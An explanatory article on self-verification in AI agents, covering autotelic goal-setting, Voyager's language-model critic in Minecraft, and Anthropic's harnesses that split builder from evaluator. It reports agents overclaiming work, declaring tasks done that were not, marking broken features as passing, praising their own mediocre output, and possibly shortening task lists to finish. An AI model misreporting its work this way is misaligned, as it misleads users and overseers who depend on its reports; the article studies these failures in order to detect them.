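# How AI agents judge their own success on tasks they set themselves

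## The loop of setting, attempting and checking a task

An AI agent is a program that works towards a task by taking actions, such as running code, editing files, clicking through web pages or moving a character in a game. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained to continue text, which writes out each action as text or code. A person usually sets the task, but some agents set their own, and some of those also judge whether they have succeeded. These agents can keep practising and collecting skills without anyone giving instructions or checking results. However, the agent's own judgment may then be the only evidence that it completed a task.

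A self-set task is one that the agent proposed itself. An agent works on such tasks in a loop with four parts. A proposer chooses the next task, a solver attempts it, a checker judges whether the attempt succeeded, and a store records the result. The proposer consults the store before choosing another task.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model tools for reading, writing and listing files, and a standing instruction to be curious. When no user asks for anything, the agent sets itself a task. In one case it chose to write a program that checks whether a year is a leap year. It then plans, writes code, runs it, reads the output and repeats. Nachkov and colleagues describe no separate checker, so the model that wrote the program also decides when the program is finished. The agent can then save a note to a file, which it reads in the next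 run before proposing another task.

Sometimes the agent failed to record in its notes that it had done a task, or recorded the result without the task, and on the next run it proposed the same task again. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they prompted it to record the task, action and outcome together. Their observations are qualitative and come from one small model, but the mechanism is general. The agent relies on its notes for all its information about past tasks, so when it proposes new ones, it treats a wrong verdict in the notes as true.

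One model can act as proposer, solver and checker, or the roles can go to quite different systems. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a proposer model writes specifications (exact statements of what a program must do) and a solver model writes programs to meet them. A formal verifier, which is conventional software, then checks each program against its specification and passes or fails it. The stored attempts and verdicts are used to train the solver and guide the proposer. The Minecraft agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model as its checker, called a critic, and keeps the programs that pass in a skill library for reuse.

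### What a goal consists of

Researchers were building goal-setting learners before language models could drive an agent. They call these learners autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work, in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their definition of a goal carries over well to language-model agents. A goal g is a pair,

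g = (z_g, R_g),

where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which takes the situation the agent has reached and returns a score for how well it meets the goal.

A robot in a maze might have the goal of reaching a door, with the door's coordinates as the description z_g. One common scoring function returns 1 if the robot is less than a distance ε from the target, and 0 otherwise. If ε is ten centimetres, the robot has to get to the door; if ε is five metres, it may succeed from across the room. These are very different goals with the same description, so setting a goal in this full sense includes setting the test for success.

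An agent can choose its own goals without defining what counts as success. Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals autotelic, but in the simpler ones engineers have already fixed the available goal descriptions and the scoring function. Such an agent can choose a lenient test only if the engineers included one. A smaller number of agents also learn the scoring function. In the survey's general algorithm, the agent revises that function as it repeats the loop, so early and late successes may have met different standards.

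A language-model agent often writes down only a description of the task (z_g), such as "Write a leap-year checker", without a scoring function (R_g). The evaluator supplies the scoring function when it reads the description and decides what would satisfy it. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right about 2024 but wrong about 1900, so whether it counts as done depends on whether the evaluator tests 1900. If the evaluator is the same model that wrote the program, it may well overlook the same case.

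Scores also steer the choice of the next goal. Some of the methods in the survey favour goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches some of the time. Others favour goals on which its performance is changing. One rule, from Akakzia and co-workers, gives each group of goals the value

v = (1 − SR) × LP,

where SR is the agent's success rate and LP is its learning progress, the size of the recent change in its competence. The agent then prefers goals that it does badly and is getting better at. It is easy to work out what a faulty checker would do to this rule. If the checker always passes a skill that the agent lacks, SR is 1 and v is 0, and the agent stops practising. If the checker always fails a skill that the agent has, SR is 0, but LP is 0 as well, and v is again 0. The agent turns elsewhere in both cases, with a wrong record of what it can do.

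### Who sets the task and who rules on it

An agent may both choose its task and judge whether it succeeded, do only one of these, or do neither. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the source of an agent's success criteria as part of autonomy. It finds that even an agent trained on rewards gets its criteria from outside, because a designer defines the reward.

At one extreme, someone other than the agent sets the task and checks the result, as in a driving test, where the examiner chooses the route and decides whether the learner passes. Benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, work the same way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how SWE-bench Verified gives a coding agent a reported issue from a public software project and then runs the project's test suite on the agent's fix.

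When a coding agent stops because it judges a user's bug fixed, the user has set the task but the agent has checked the result. The check can also be separated from the model that did the work. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes letting the working model decide when it is finished and, as a contrast, the /goal command. With /goal, the user types a condition, and a second, smaller model checks after each turn whether it holds. A user can also attach a script that does the checking. The user sets the task in all three cases, but the check is progressively further removed from the model that did the work.

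Someone who writes "tidy the garage" on a list and later crosses it off has set the task, decided what counts as tidy, and checked the result. The agent with the leap-year program does the same, as do coding agents that write their own task lists and tests. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent that writes its own tasks and the functions that evaluate them, and is trained using the resulting scores.

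Here too, "self-set" is a matter of degree. Nachkov and colleagues point out that an agent's goals always stay within the limits set by its implementation and its system prompt, the standing instructions its developers wrote. Even a prompt as vague as a request for creative impact narrows the agent's choice of goals.

The three everyday cases leave out a mixed arrangement, in which the agent sets the criterion but not the verdict. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, the proposer writes the specification, and the verifier gives a verdict that neither the proposer nor the solver can change. In a strictly external check, the agent would neither choose nor produce the criterion or the verdict, so this check is only half external. If the proposer writes a trivial specification, the verifier can correctly confirm a trivial success.

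### What the checker has to go on

Checkers also differ in the evidence they can access. They may use the agent's account of what it did, the log of its actions, the state of the world afterwards, or the result of running a test, listed here from closest to the agent's own words to furthest from them. Most of the examples below come from tasks that users or benchmark designers set, but they also apply to self-set tasks because the limits come from the evidence, regardless of who chose the task.

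*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies, "Done—report updated." A checker that sees only this reply cannot tell whether the agent did the work correctly. With the log, it can check whether the agent consulted the user's Chase bank account before reporting a total. With the saved files, it can see the savings goal now in the budget. It needs both the log and the files to find the agent's mistake, because the report puts spending at Amazon at $1,147 while the account data that the agent retrieved show $1,832.48.

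The agent's account is the weakest of these sources. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents reviewing sets of files, concludes that the final report does not reliably reflect what the agent did. Some checkers appear to go beyond that account but still depend heavily on the agent. The second model behind /goal reads the conversation but runs no commands and opens no files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the working model's output can demonstrate, such as a test result printed in the conversation.

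A log written by the surrounding software rather than the model reveals when an agent claims steps it never took. It is less reliable evidence of what is true outside the log. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes the recorded state from the true state, using the example of a telecom agent that must not restore a line whose contract has ended. If the customer record the agent sees is out of date, the log can look entirely proper even though the contract has ended.

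The state of the world is better evidence of outcomes than the agent's log. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a user that their flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. But state is a poor record of the agent's conduct, because many actions leave no trace in it. The log and the state are therefore complementary, and a checker that replaces one with the other loses some evidence.

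Huang states the underlying limit as a proposition. Let q be what a checker observes of a run, and let f be the fact it must judge, such as whether the task is done. A rule h that gives the right answer on every run, so that f = h(q), exists exactly when all runs with the same q also have the same f. Suppose two runs both end in "Done—report updated", but one has the right total and the other has the wrong total. A checker that observes only the reply must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. However well it reasons, it needs more evidence to tell them apart.

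Running a test produces new evidence. A leap-year program's file and log may not reveal its fault with 1900, but running the program on 1900 does. However, a test covers only what its author thought to include. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed the tests it ran, pushed its work to a branch (a parallel copy of the code) and reported "Done". The pull request that the user wanted updated was tracking a different branch, so the request was still unmet even though the test results were accurate.

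### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A checker gives a yes or a no, and the task is either done or not, which leaves four possibilities.

| | The task is done | The task is not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker rules it done** | correct pass | false completion |
| **Checker rules it not done** | false rejection | correct fail |

*VeriCUA* (2026), which tests a checker for agents that operate ordinary software, reports an example of each error, both on tasks given to the agent. One agent recorded three clips when asked for a single video. Two rival automated judges passed the run, but the checker detected the false completion by reading the app's media store. Another agent queued items for playback in the order requested, which only the app's own database could confirm, and both rivals failed it.

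The term "false completion" applies to an agent's report as well as to a checker's ruling. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a claim of completion a "false success" when the state of the environment contradicts it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, make a similar comparison using two yes-or-no judgements: whether the log supports completion and whether the final report claims it. They study reports that claim more than the log supports, and set aside agents that finish a task without claiming to. An agent that reports its failure counts as faithful. When an agent checks its own work, its report and its verdict are usually the same sentence, so testing one against the evidence also tests the other.

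Overclaiming is a narrower error, in which the agent reports work that its own record shows it did not do. An agent that claims to have read ten files after opening eight has overclaimed, even if its fix works. The telecom agent with the outdated record may report every step accurately and still be wrong that the task is done.

Many such loops allow retries, which make it less likely that a good solver's task is rejected but more likely that a failed task is recorded as done. The solver tries again after a rejection and stops after a pass, when the result goes into the store. Suppose the solver cannot do the task at all, the checker wrongly passes a failed attempt with probability α, and the loop allows k attempts. The chance that the task ends up in the store as done is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α at 10% and four attempts, that is about 34%. If instead the solver succeeds every time and the checker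 wrongly rejects a good attempt with the same 10% probability, the chance that it rejects all four is 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand. These figures assume that the checker's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If the checker has a fixed blind spot and the solver keeps making the same mistake, the checker passes the first attempt and there are no retries.

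## Voyager's language-model critic in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game with no set aim, so it suits an agent that sets its own tasks. Players explore a large world built of blocks, dig up materials and craft them into tools, and better tools let them mine rarer materials. This progression, from wood through stone and iron to diamond, is the game's tech tree. Wang and colleagues present Voyager as the first language-model agent that keeps exploring and learning in Minecraft without human help.

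Voyager uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as proposer, solver and critic, with a separate prompt for each role. GPT-4's weights are frozen while the agent plays, so the critic's verdicts do not train it. Voyager keeps what it learns as text, in a list of completed tasks, a list of failed tasks and the skill library. The critic's verdicts determine what goes into all three.

### One task, from proposal to verdict

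The proposer receives a written description of the agent's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, the time of day, the type of terrain, and the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks. It also receives both task lists, along with questions and answers about the game that a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, generates. Its goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible, without choosing anything too hard for the agent's current skills. It replies with one short task, such as "Obtain a wood log".

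Wang and colleagues release this information gradually. At first the proposer sees only a few basic inventory items, the agent's equipment and position, and the surrounding blocks. It sees nearby creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health and hunger after fifteen. A task counts as completed when the critic passes it, so a lenient critic would also speed up this schedule.

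The solver then writes a JavaScript program that controls the character, mostly by calling ready-made functions for mining, crafting or fighting. The solver's prompt includes the five stored programs that seem most relevant to the task. When the game runs the program, the solver gets any code errors and progress messages, such as a note that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots.

A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the agent's state after the program runs, and judges whether the program achieved the task. If the program passes, Voyager stores it in the skill library, adds the task to the completed list and prompts the proposer for another. If it fails, the critic writes a critique, and the solver tries again with the old code, the game's feedback and the critique in its prompt. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to the failed list and moves on,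 though the proposer may suggest it again later.

The game's feedback cannot replace the critic, because a program can run without errors and still leave the task undone. The proposer invents tasks as it goes, so programmers don't know in advance which tests to write. Wang and colleagues use a language model to avoid writing a test by hand for each task.

### What the critic sees and returns

An appendix to the Voyager paper prints the critic's full prompt. The critic is given the task, some general advice on how to do it, and the terrain type, time, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and contents of any chests the agent has found. It is not given the program, the errors or the progress messages. One stored program ends by logging a message that it has smelted five pieces of raw iron, but the critic has to look for the iron in the inventory.

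The critic replies in a fixed format with fields for its reasoning, a true-or-false value for success, and a critique. The reasoning comes first so that the model works through the evidence before judging whether the task succeeded.

Wang and colleagues put seven worked examples in the critic's prompt. In one, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the inventory holds a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks. The reasoning given is that the agent has enough materials but has not made the pickaxe. Success is therefore marked false, and the critique is to craft the pickaxe at the crafting table with three planks and two sticks. In a live run, this advice would appear in the solver's next prompt, and the critic would then check the new inventory for a pickaxe.

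Other verdicts require knowledge of the game. In another example, the task is to mine five blocks of iron ore, and the inventory shows five pieces of raw iron. The critic should pass the task because mining iron ore yields raw iron. GPT-4 learned such facts from its training text. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, points out that Voyager's model knows from the start that zombies drop rotten flesh, whereas a player facing something truly new would not. Such prior knowledge also helps the critic, which would often not know what evidence to look for in an unfamiliar world.

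Several examples also rely on evidence that could be present even if the agent had not done the task. The last column of this table shows what follows from the critic's written rules, not observed errors.

| Task | Evidence that earns a pass | How an undone task could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | At least three logs in the inventory | The agent already had the logs |
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | The flesh came from an earlier fight |
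| Eat one item of food | A full hunger bar | The bar was already full |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat nearby | The wheat was already growing there |

The critic receives only the final state, and the inventory carries over from one task to the next. An agent that has just killed a zombie can look identical to one that still carries flesh from an earlier kill, so by Huang's proposition the critic must judge both the same way. The eating rule could also lead the critic to reject a completed task, because a very hungry agent may eat the food and still not fill its hunger bar.

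At least one of these problems came up in practice. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) extended Voyager to building tasks and found that the agents were confused about items already in the inventory. Smyth and Suglia told the proposer to state the total number wanted, so an agent that has four logs and needs eleven gets the task of gathering eleven. The final inventory then shows whether the agent has enough logs, but not whether it has just gathered them.

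In Voyager, the game executes the program and keeps a reliable record of the inventory, but a language model decides whether that inventory satisfies the task. Descriptions of Voyager sometimes make this check sound more mechanical than it is. For example, *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, lists Voyager among systems with "deterministic execution verification".

### How the checker limits the goals

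Wang and colleagues wrote the proposer's instructions to suit a critic that works only from text. The proposer should avoid tasks that can't be verified from the player's status alone, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a certain size, which would have to be checked on the screen. It should also avoid all placing, building, planting and trading tasks.

The suggested tasks include mining, crafting, smelting, cooking, killing and equipping. Most of these leave an item in the inventory or in the character's hands. Killing often leaves only indirect evidence, so the critic has to infer from rotten flesh that a zombie was killed.

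Voyager's critic reads only text, so Wang and colleagues let the agent choose its own tasks only from those the critic has some chance of judging. They also set limits for other reasons, such as forbidding the proposer to suggest building a shelter because they wanted the agent to keep exploring.

The ban on unverifiable tasks is only an instruction to a language model, so the proposer may not always follow it. The critic's prompt includes the wheat-planting example and a note that nearby blocks are useful for placing tasks, even though the proposer is told never to suggest planting or placing tasks.

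A permitted task can also include a condition that the critic cannot check. Wang and colleagues ask the solver to choose program names that reveal the task, and one program in the skill library is called catchFiveFishSafely. It finds water, equips a fishing rod and fishes five times, restarting if the game cancels a cast. Nothing else in it concerns safety. The critic can see five fish in the inventory but can learn little from it about the danger, especially since the character keeps its inventory when it dies and comes back to life.

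### What the item count measures

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, and it set all its own tasks. Each run lasted 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of asking the model for code. The main text reports that Voyager obtained 63 unique items, 3.3 times as many as the best competing method. The appendix lists 63, 58 and 67 items for the three runs, an average of just under 63.

Voyager's item count does not depend on the critic, because the game's software keeps the inventory. If the critic had passed failed tasks, the list of completed tasks would have grown but the item count would not. Other results, such as how far the agent travelled and how quickly it made iron tools, also do not depend on the critic. These results provide an outside measure of Voyager's progress, but they do not verify the critic's individual verdicts.

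The item count is weak evidence of whether the critic's verdicts were right. Some items, such as dirt and gravel, are easy to pick up while doing something else. An agent could also fail a task, be judged successful, and still collect many items during the attempt. With only three runs per method, small differences between methods would mean little, but this gap is large.

The competing methods also show that a critic is not enough on its own. Wang and colleagues gave one of them, Reflexion, the same self-verification module, but it had no proposer and was told only to explore and get as many items as possible. It found five items in each run. AutoGPT, which had no critic, broke the same aim into smaller, more specific goals and counted each as complete if the program ran without an error, a much cruder test. It found 11, 22 and 25 items.

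### What the ablation shows

Wang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much performance drops. Without self-verification, Voyager found 73% fewer items, or about 17 instead of 63. The researchers call self-verification the most important of the three kinds of feedback, the others being progress messages and code errors. Replacing the proposer with a random choice from 101 items caused a larger drop, of 93%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, repeats the 73% as the effect of removing the critic. The figure can be cited in support of self-verification, but it doesn't measure how accurate the critic is.

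Without a critic, the reduced agent had no signal to stop, so it wrote a program and revised it three times for every task. At four rounds per task, 160 iterations cover only 40 tasks. The full agent moves on as soon as the critic passes a program, so it could cover 160 tasks if every first attempt passed. If each task brought in the same number of new items, this difference alone could leave the reduced agent with up to 75% fewer items than the full agent.

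The full agent surely needed several rounds for some tasks, so the rounds saved by stopping early probably explain only part of the loss. The critic also advises the solver and keeps programs out of the library if it judges that they failed. Removing self-verification removes the stop signal, the advice and the filter together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Wang and colleagues also do not explain which programs the reduced agent stored without the critic's verdicts.

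A fairly inaccurate critic could still save many rounds. If the solver always succeeded and the critic wrongly rejected a good program one time in five, independently each time, the agent would need about 1.25 rounds per task on average, compared with four for the agent without a critic. It would complete about three times as many tasks in the same number of rounds.

The paper gives no accuracy figure for the critic in either the main text or the appendices. Wang and colleagues measured how reliably Voyager retrieves stored programs, and found the relevant program among the top five results in 96.5% of 309 samples. They did not similarly check the critic's verdicts against the game, or test a weaker or stronger critic. When they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing code, they kept GPT-4 as the critic. Their ablation of the critic therefore shows only that Voyager does far better with this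 critic than with a fixed four rounds per task.

### The failures that Wang and colleagues report

Wang and colleagues say that self-verification occasionally fails. In their one example, a false rejection, the critic did not recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. The critic's prompt includes a worked example linking rotten flesh to zombies but nothing similar for spiders, so the model may not have generalised from zombies to spiders.

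Retries would not help much with an error like this, because the four verdicts are not independent. The string stays in the inventory, and the critic runs at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. It may well misread the string in all four rounds. Voyager would then discard a working program and add the task to a list that the proposer's prompt labels "too hard", which would also misinform the proposer about what the agent can do.

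The proposer also made mistakes, sometimes asking for a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. No program can produce these items, so the critic should always judge such tasks as failures. If it does, an impossible task wastes up to four rounds but adds nothing false to the library.

A near miss is harder to judge. In one example, the solver tried to craft an acacia axe, got an error because the game has no such item, and made a wooden axe instead. If the proposer had asked for an acacia axe, the critic would have to decide whether a wooden one was close enough. Accepting it would make some sense, since the agent made the nearest real item, but the agent would have quietly changed the task.

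Wang and colleagues describe no false completions, but this is weak evidence that there were none. A false rejection is easy to notice because the agent keeps retrying a task it has already completed. After a false completion, the agent stores the program and moves on, and nothing looks wrong until the program fails in later use.

### Human critics and screenshots

The version of GPT-4 that Voyager used could not process images, so the agent could not see what it built. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of having people help. In one, a person looked at the structure and acted as the critic, pointing out spatial mistakes for the solver to fix. In the other, a person acted as the proposer and broke a large building task into small steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game's world. Wang and colleagues present these builds as a demonstration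 and do not report success rates. The human critic is an external check, but needing a person for every attempt defeats much of the purpose of an agent that practises alone.

Smyth and Suglia used GPT-4o, which can process images, as the critic. After each program runs, their system gives the critic a screenshot from the character's point of view, and this is the main evidence for judging building tasks. The proposer and the solver also receive screenshots. Because the critic could now judge buildings, Smyth and Suglia could delete the old rules against building tasks and change the proposer's aim to becoming the best builder in Minecraft.

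The researchers then tested whether the critic's verdicts were right. They switched off the proposer and set five building tasks themselves, with ten attempts at each, half in a flat world and half in ordinary terrain. The critic judged each attempt, and the ones it marked as successful were reviewed manually.

| Structure | Passed by the critic | Confirmed by manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 of 10 | 7 |
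| Wall | 2 of 10 | 2 |
| Stairs | 6 of 10 | 6 |
| Nether portal | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 4 of 10 | 2 |
| All | 20 of 50 | 18 |

Two of the critic's 20 passes (10%) were false completions. Both were pyramids, and they made up half of the pyramid passes. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false passes runs from about 3% to about 30%. Smyth and Suglia report no false rejections, but they describe the manual review mainly as a way to confirm successes.

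Smyth and Suglia do not explain why the critic got the pyramids wrong, but it may be partly because the critic had only a single view. The task called for three square tiers, six, four and two blocks wide, and a picture from the ground can easily hide the far side. The solver also controls the view, because the camera sits at the character's head and the solver decides where the character stands. Smyth and Suglia told the solver to find a good position after building and to move if something blocked the view, but it often ignored this instruction. The agent therefore influences the evidence the critic uses to judge it, even though it only aims to get a clear picture.

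In one worked example in the new critic's prompt, the task is to build a pole, but the screenshot shows only rocky ground. The sample answer includes the possibility that the pole is outside the picture, but it still marks the task as failed and instructs the agent to build the pole and stand where it can see it. This approach can reject a finished pole and waste a round, but it avoids passing one that the critic has never seen.

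These error counts come from tasks that the researchers set. In a separate experiment, VoyagerVision chose its own building tasks and gathered its own materials over 50 iterations. Across 12 runs, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures and succeeded at 39% of the building tasks it attempted. Smyth and Suglia describe manual review only for the fixed tests, so these figures may come from the critic's own verdicts. Minecraft records items but not finished structures such as pyramids, so the figures can't be checked against the game's own count, as Voyager's exploration results could.

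Success rates on self-set tasks are also hard to interpret because the agent chooses the tasks, so a higher rate may reflect easier tasks rather than better building. In the fixed tests, the agent had 12 confirmed successes out of 25 in the flat world and 6 out of 25 in ordinary terrain. In the open-ended runs the order reversed, with success rates of 33% in the flat world and 45% in ordinary terrain. Smyth and Suglia consider the second difference minor, and it may be due to chance, but the proposer may also have picked harder structures in the flat world.

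### Other Minecraft critics

Later Minecraft agents have changed the evidence their critics use, but their designers have rarely measured the critics' errors. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows a language-model critic how the inventory changed after each action. This addresses the main weakness in Voyager's check, because wood logs the agent already had do not appear as a change. A success that leaves the inventory unchanged, such as killing a spider and picking up nothing, can still mislead the critic.

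Odyssey also depends less on its critic, because its 223 skills come ready-made and the agent does not have to decide which of its own programs to keep. Liu and colleagues tested the agent without its planner and without its skill library, but not without its critic. They reran Voyager only with cheaper models, because they estimated that using GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment. That cost may be one reason nobody has gone back to measure the original critic.

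The validator in *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judges each step by comparing snapshots of inventory, equipment and position from before and after it. It also uses information about nearby blocks and creatures and recent chat. It must cite the changes it relied on and give a confidence score. When it reports a failure or an uncertain result, the player decides what to do next. Experienced players set the tasks, so the study does not test self-set goals.

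Mohan Doss and colleagues report 71 failures in 216 steps, or about 33%. They don't report how often the validator was wrong, so the 33% combines the agent's failures with any mistakes in judging them. Among the papers on these later systems, only VoyagerVision compares the critic's verdicts with a human check, for 50 attempts at five structures that the agent did not choose.

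## Coding agents that write their own task lists and tests

In Minecraft, researchers can compare a critic's verdicts with the game's inventory, but a half-built program has no such record of whether its search box works, so someone has to write a test. A coding agent, which writes and edits software, often writes that test itself, along with much of its own task list. For example, if a user asks in one sentence for a copy of a chat application, the agent expands the request into a specification, splits it into features, writes code and tests for each feature, and marks the features done as it goes.

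These agents only partly set their own tasks, because the user still sets the overall goal. The user asked for a chat application, but the agent decided that it needed a button for starting a new conversation and what the button should do. The agent can therefore wrongly judge its work complete in two ways. It may mark the button done when it doesn't work, or it may build every feature on its list correctly when the list omits something the user needed. Checking each listed feature can reveal the first error but not the second.

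### A feature list that starts out failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with projects too long for one session. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each new session starts with no memory of the last. A harness is the software that runs a model's tools, saves its files and starts new sessions. Even Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading coding model, fell short when it had a simple harness and only a short prompt, such as a request to clone Anthropic's chat site.

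The agent failed in two ways. Often it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving a half-finished feature with no explanation for the next session. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that earlier sessions had made progress, and declare the job done. Without a list of what the job included, it had nothing to compare that progress with.

Anthropic responded by giving the first session a different prompt from the later ones. The agent in that session, called the initializer, expands the user's request into a file of features, more than 200 for the chat site. Each entry has a description, a few steps for checking the feature, and a "passes" field, which the initializer sets to false. For the new-conversation button, the steps are to open the main interface, click the button, and check that a new conversation appears with a welcome screen and an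 entry in the sidebar.

In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe what the agent does in each later session. It reads the progress notes, starts the application, quickly tests that the application still works, and picks exactly one failing feature. After building the feature, the agent checks it by operating the application through a program that controls a web browser. If the check succeeds, the agent saves the code and changes "passes" to true.

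According to Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a summary of this design, later agents may change only the "passes" field, never the descriptions or the steps. Otherwise, an agent could finish the project by shortening the list. The file is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it than Markdown text. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the format doesn't prevent such edits, so the rule, like Voyager's ban on unverifiable tasks, works only if the model follows it.

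The task list sets the success criteria before any code is written, which makes it harder for a later session to mistake partial progress for a finished project. But the agent that builds a feature still decides whether it passes. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another summary of the design, reports that agents often marked features complete while the interface was still broken, because they had only run unit tests, which check one piece of a program in isolation. Anthropic therefore had its agents use the application in a browser.

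A long list written at the start can also preserve early mistakes. Wilson said that the initializer could write down hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out poor design decisions. A session that is only allowed to change "passes" cannot remove a feature that does not belong on the list.

### Separating the builder from the judge

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which the agent that built something no longer judged it. When agents evaluated their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a layout is good, but agents also misjudged their work on tasks with checkable results.

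Rajasekaran borrowed an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images or other data and another tries to tell them from real examples. In Rajasekaran's system, a "generator" agent builds and an "evaluator" agent criticises the result. Only the division of roles carries over, because the models' weights stay fixed and the generator receives the criticism as text.

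Rajasekaran first applied the idea to web page design, giving the generator and the evaluator four written criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique for the generator. After 5 to 15 rounds, the scores had usually risen and levelled off. Rajasekaran had tuned the evaluator with examples of scored designs, but still regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so a rising score was only a rough guide to what Rajasekaran wanted.

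The written criteria also made the generator's first attempt noticeably better than a page built without them, before the evaluator had criticised anything. Some of the benefit in this kind of system may therefore come from telling the generator what counts as good, in which case comparing the system with an unprompted generator would overstate the evaluator's contribution.

To build whole applications, Rajasekaran added a third agent, the planner, which turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious but to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would spread into everything built afterwards. The generator then worked in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification. After each sprint, the evaluator used the running application as a user would and tested its interface, server and database. It scored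 the work for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator got a detailed list of faults.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the evaluator could object to excessive scope, weak tests or missing edge cases (unusual inputs or situations that break a program). The two agents exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract", and the generator wrote code only after that. The contract for one sprint on a level editor had 27 criteria.

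In Colas and colleagues' notation for goals, the planner writes the description z_g and the contract supplies the scoring function R_g. R_g should be settled before the code is written, because a generator that writes the criterion afterwards can easily describe whatever its code already does. However, the user takes no part in negotiating the contract, so the system as a whole is still verifying its own work. If the planner has misunderstood the request, the generator can build the wrong thing and the evaluator can correctly confirm that it matches the contract.

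The evaluator also needed a lot of correction. In early runs, it found real faults, decided they weren't a big deal, and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for places where its judgment differed from a person's, and rewrote its prompt. This took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. Rajasekaran still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

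### One request with and without the harness

Rajasekaran asked a single agent and the full harness, both running Claude Opus 4.5, to build a tool for making retro 2D games. The request included a level editor, an editor for the characters' images, behaviours for the characters, and a mode for playing the games. *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

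The single agent's application looked about right at first. The editors opened and characters appeared on the screen, but the game did not respond to any input in play mode. The connection between the code that defined the characters and the code that ran the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this. The agent finished without catching the fault, which it could have found by pressing an arrow key.

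In the harness, the planner expanded the request into 16 features, including sound, animation and tools for generating levels with AI, over ten sprints. The finished game was playable but had faults, such as a character that sank into a platform after landing on it and a wall too high to jump over.

The evaluator's log shows the kind of bug it caught along the way:

- A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the two ends of the drag.
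- The delete key did nothing, because the code required two selections and a click made only one.
- The server rejected requests to reorder animation frames, because it tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

Prabaker and Wilson say the last of these had passed unit tests. The server matched addresses to functions in the wrong order, so the function for reordering frames could be correct and still never run.

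This uncontrolled comparison covers one request with one run per method, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. Besides the evaluator, the harness run had a planner, contracts and 18 times as long to work, so the gap can't be credited to the evaluator alone. Rajasekaran doesn't report how often the evaluator wrongly passed work, although undiscovered bugs remained in features it had not tested thoroughly. The strongest evidence for the evaluator is its list of specific bugs, since each one was in work that the generator had already handed over.

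### What a newer model changed

Rajasekaran tried to simplify the harness because it was slow and expensive. A drastically simplified version did not match the original's results, so Rajasekaran began removing one component at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave another reason to simplify. The new model could build coherently for over two hours without having the work divided into sprints, so the sprints were unnecessary. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built a less complete application without it. The evaluator now judged the finished build instead of each sprint.

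Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. The tasks were close to that limit for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 could do more alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. Results from Opus 4.5 may therefore understate what a later model can build without a separate evaluator.

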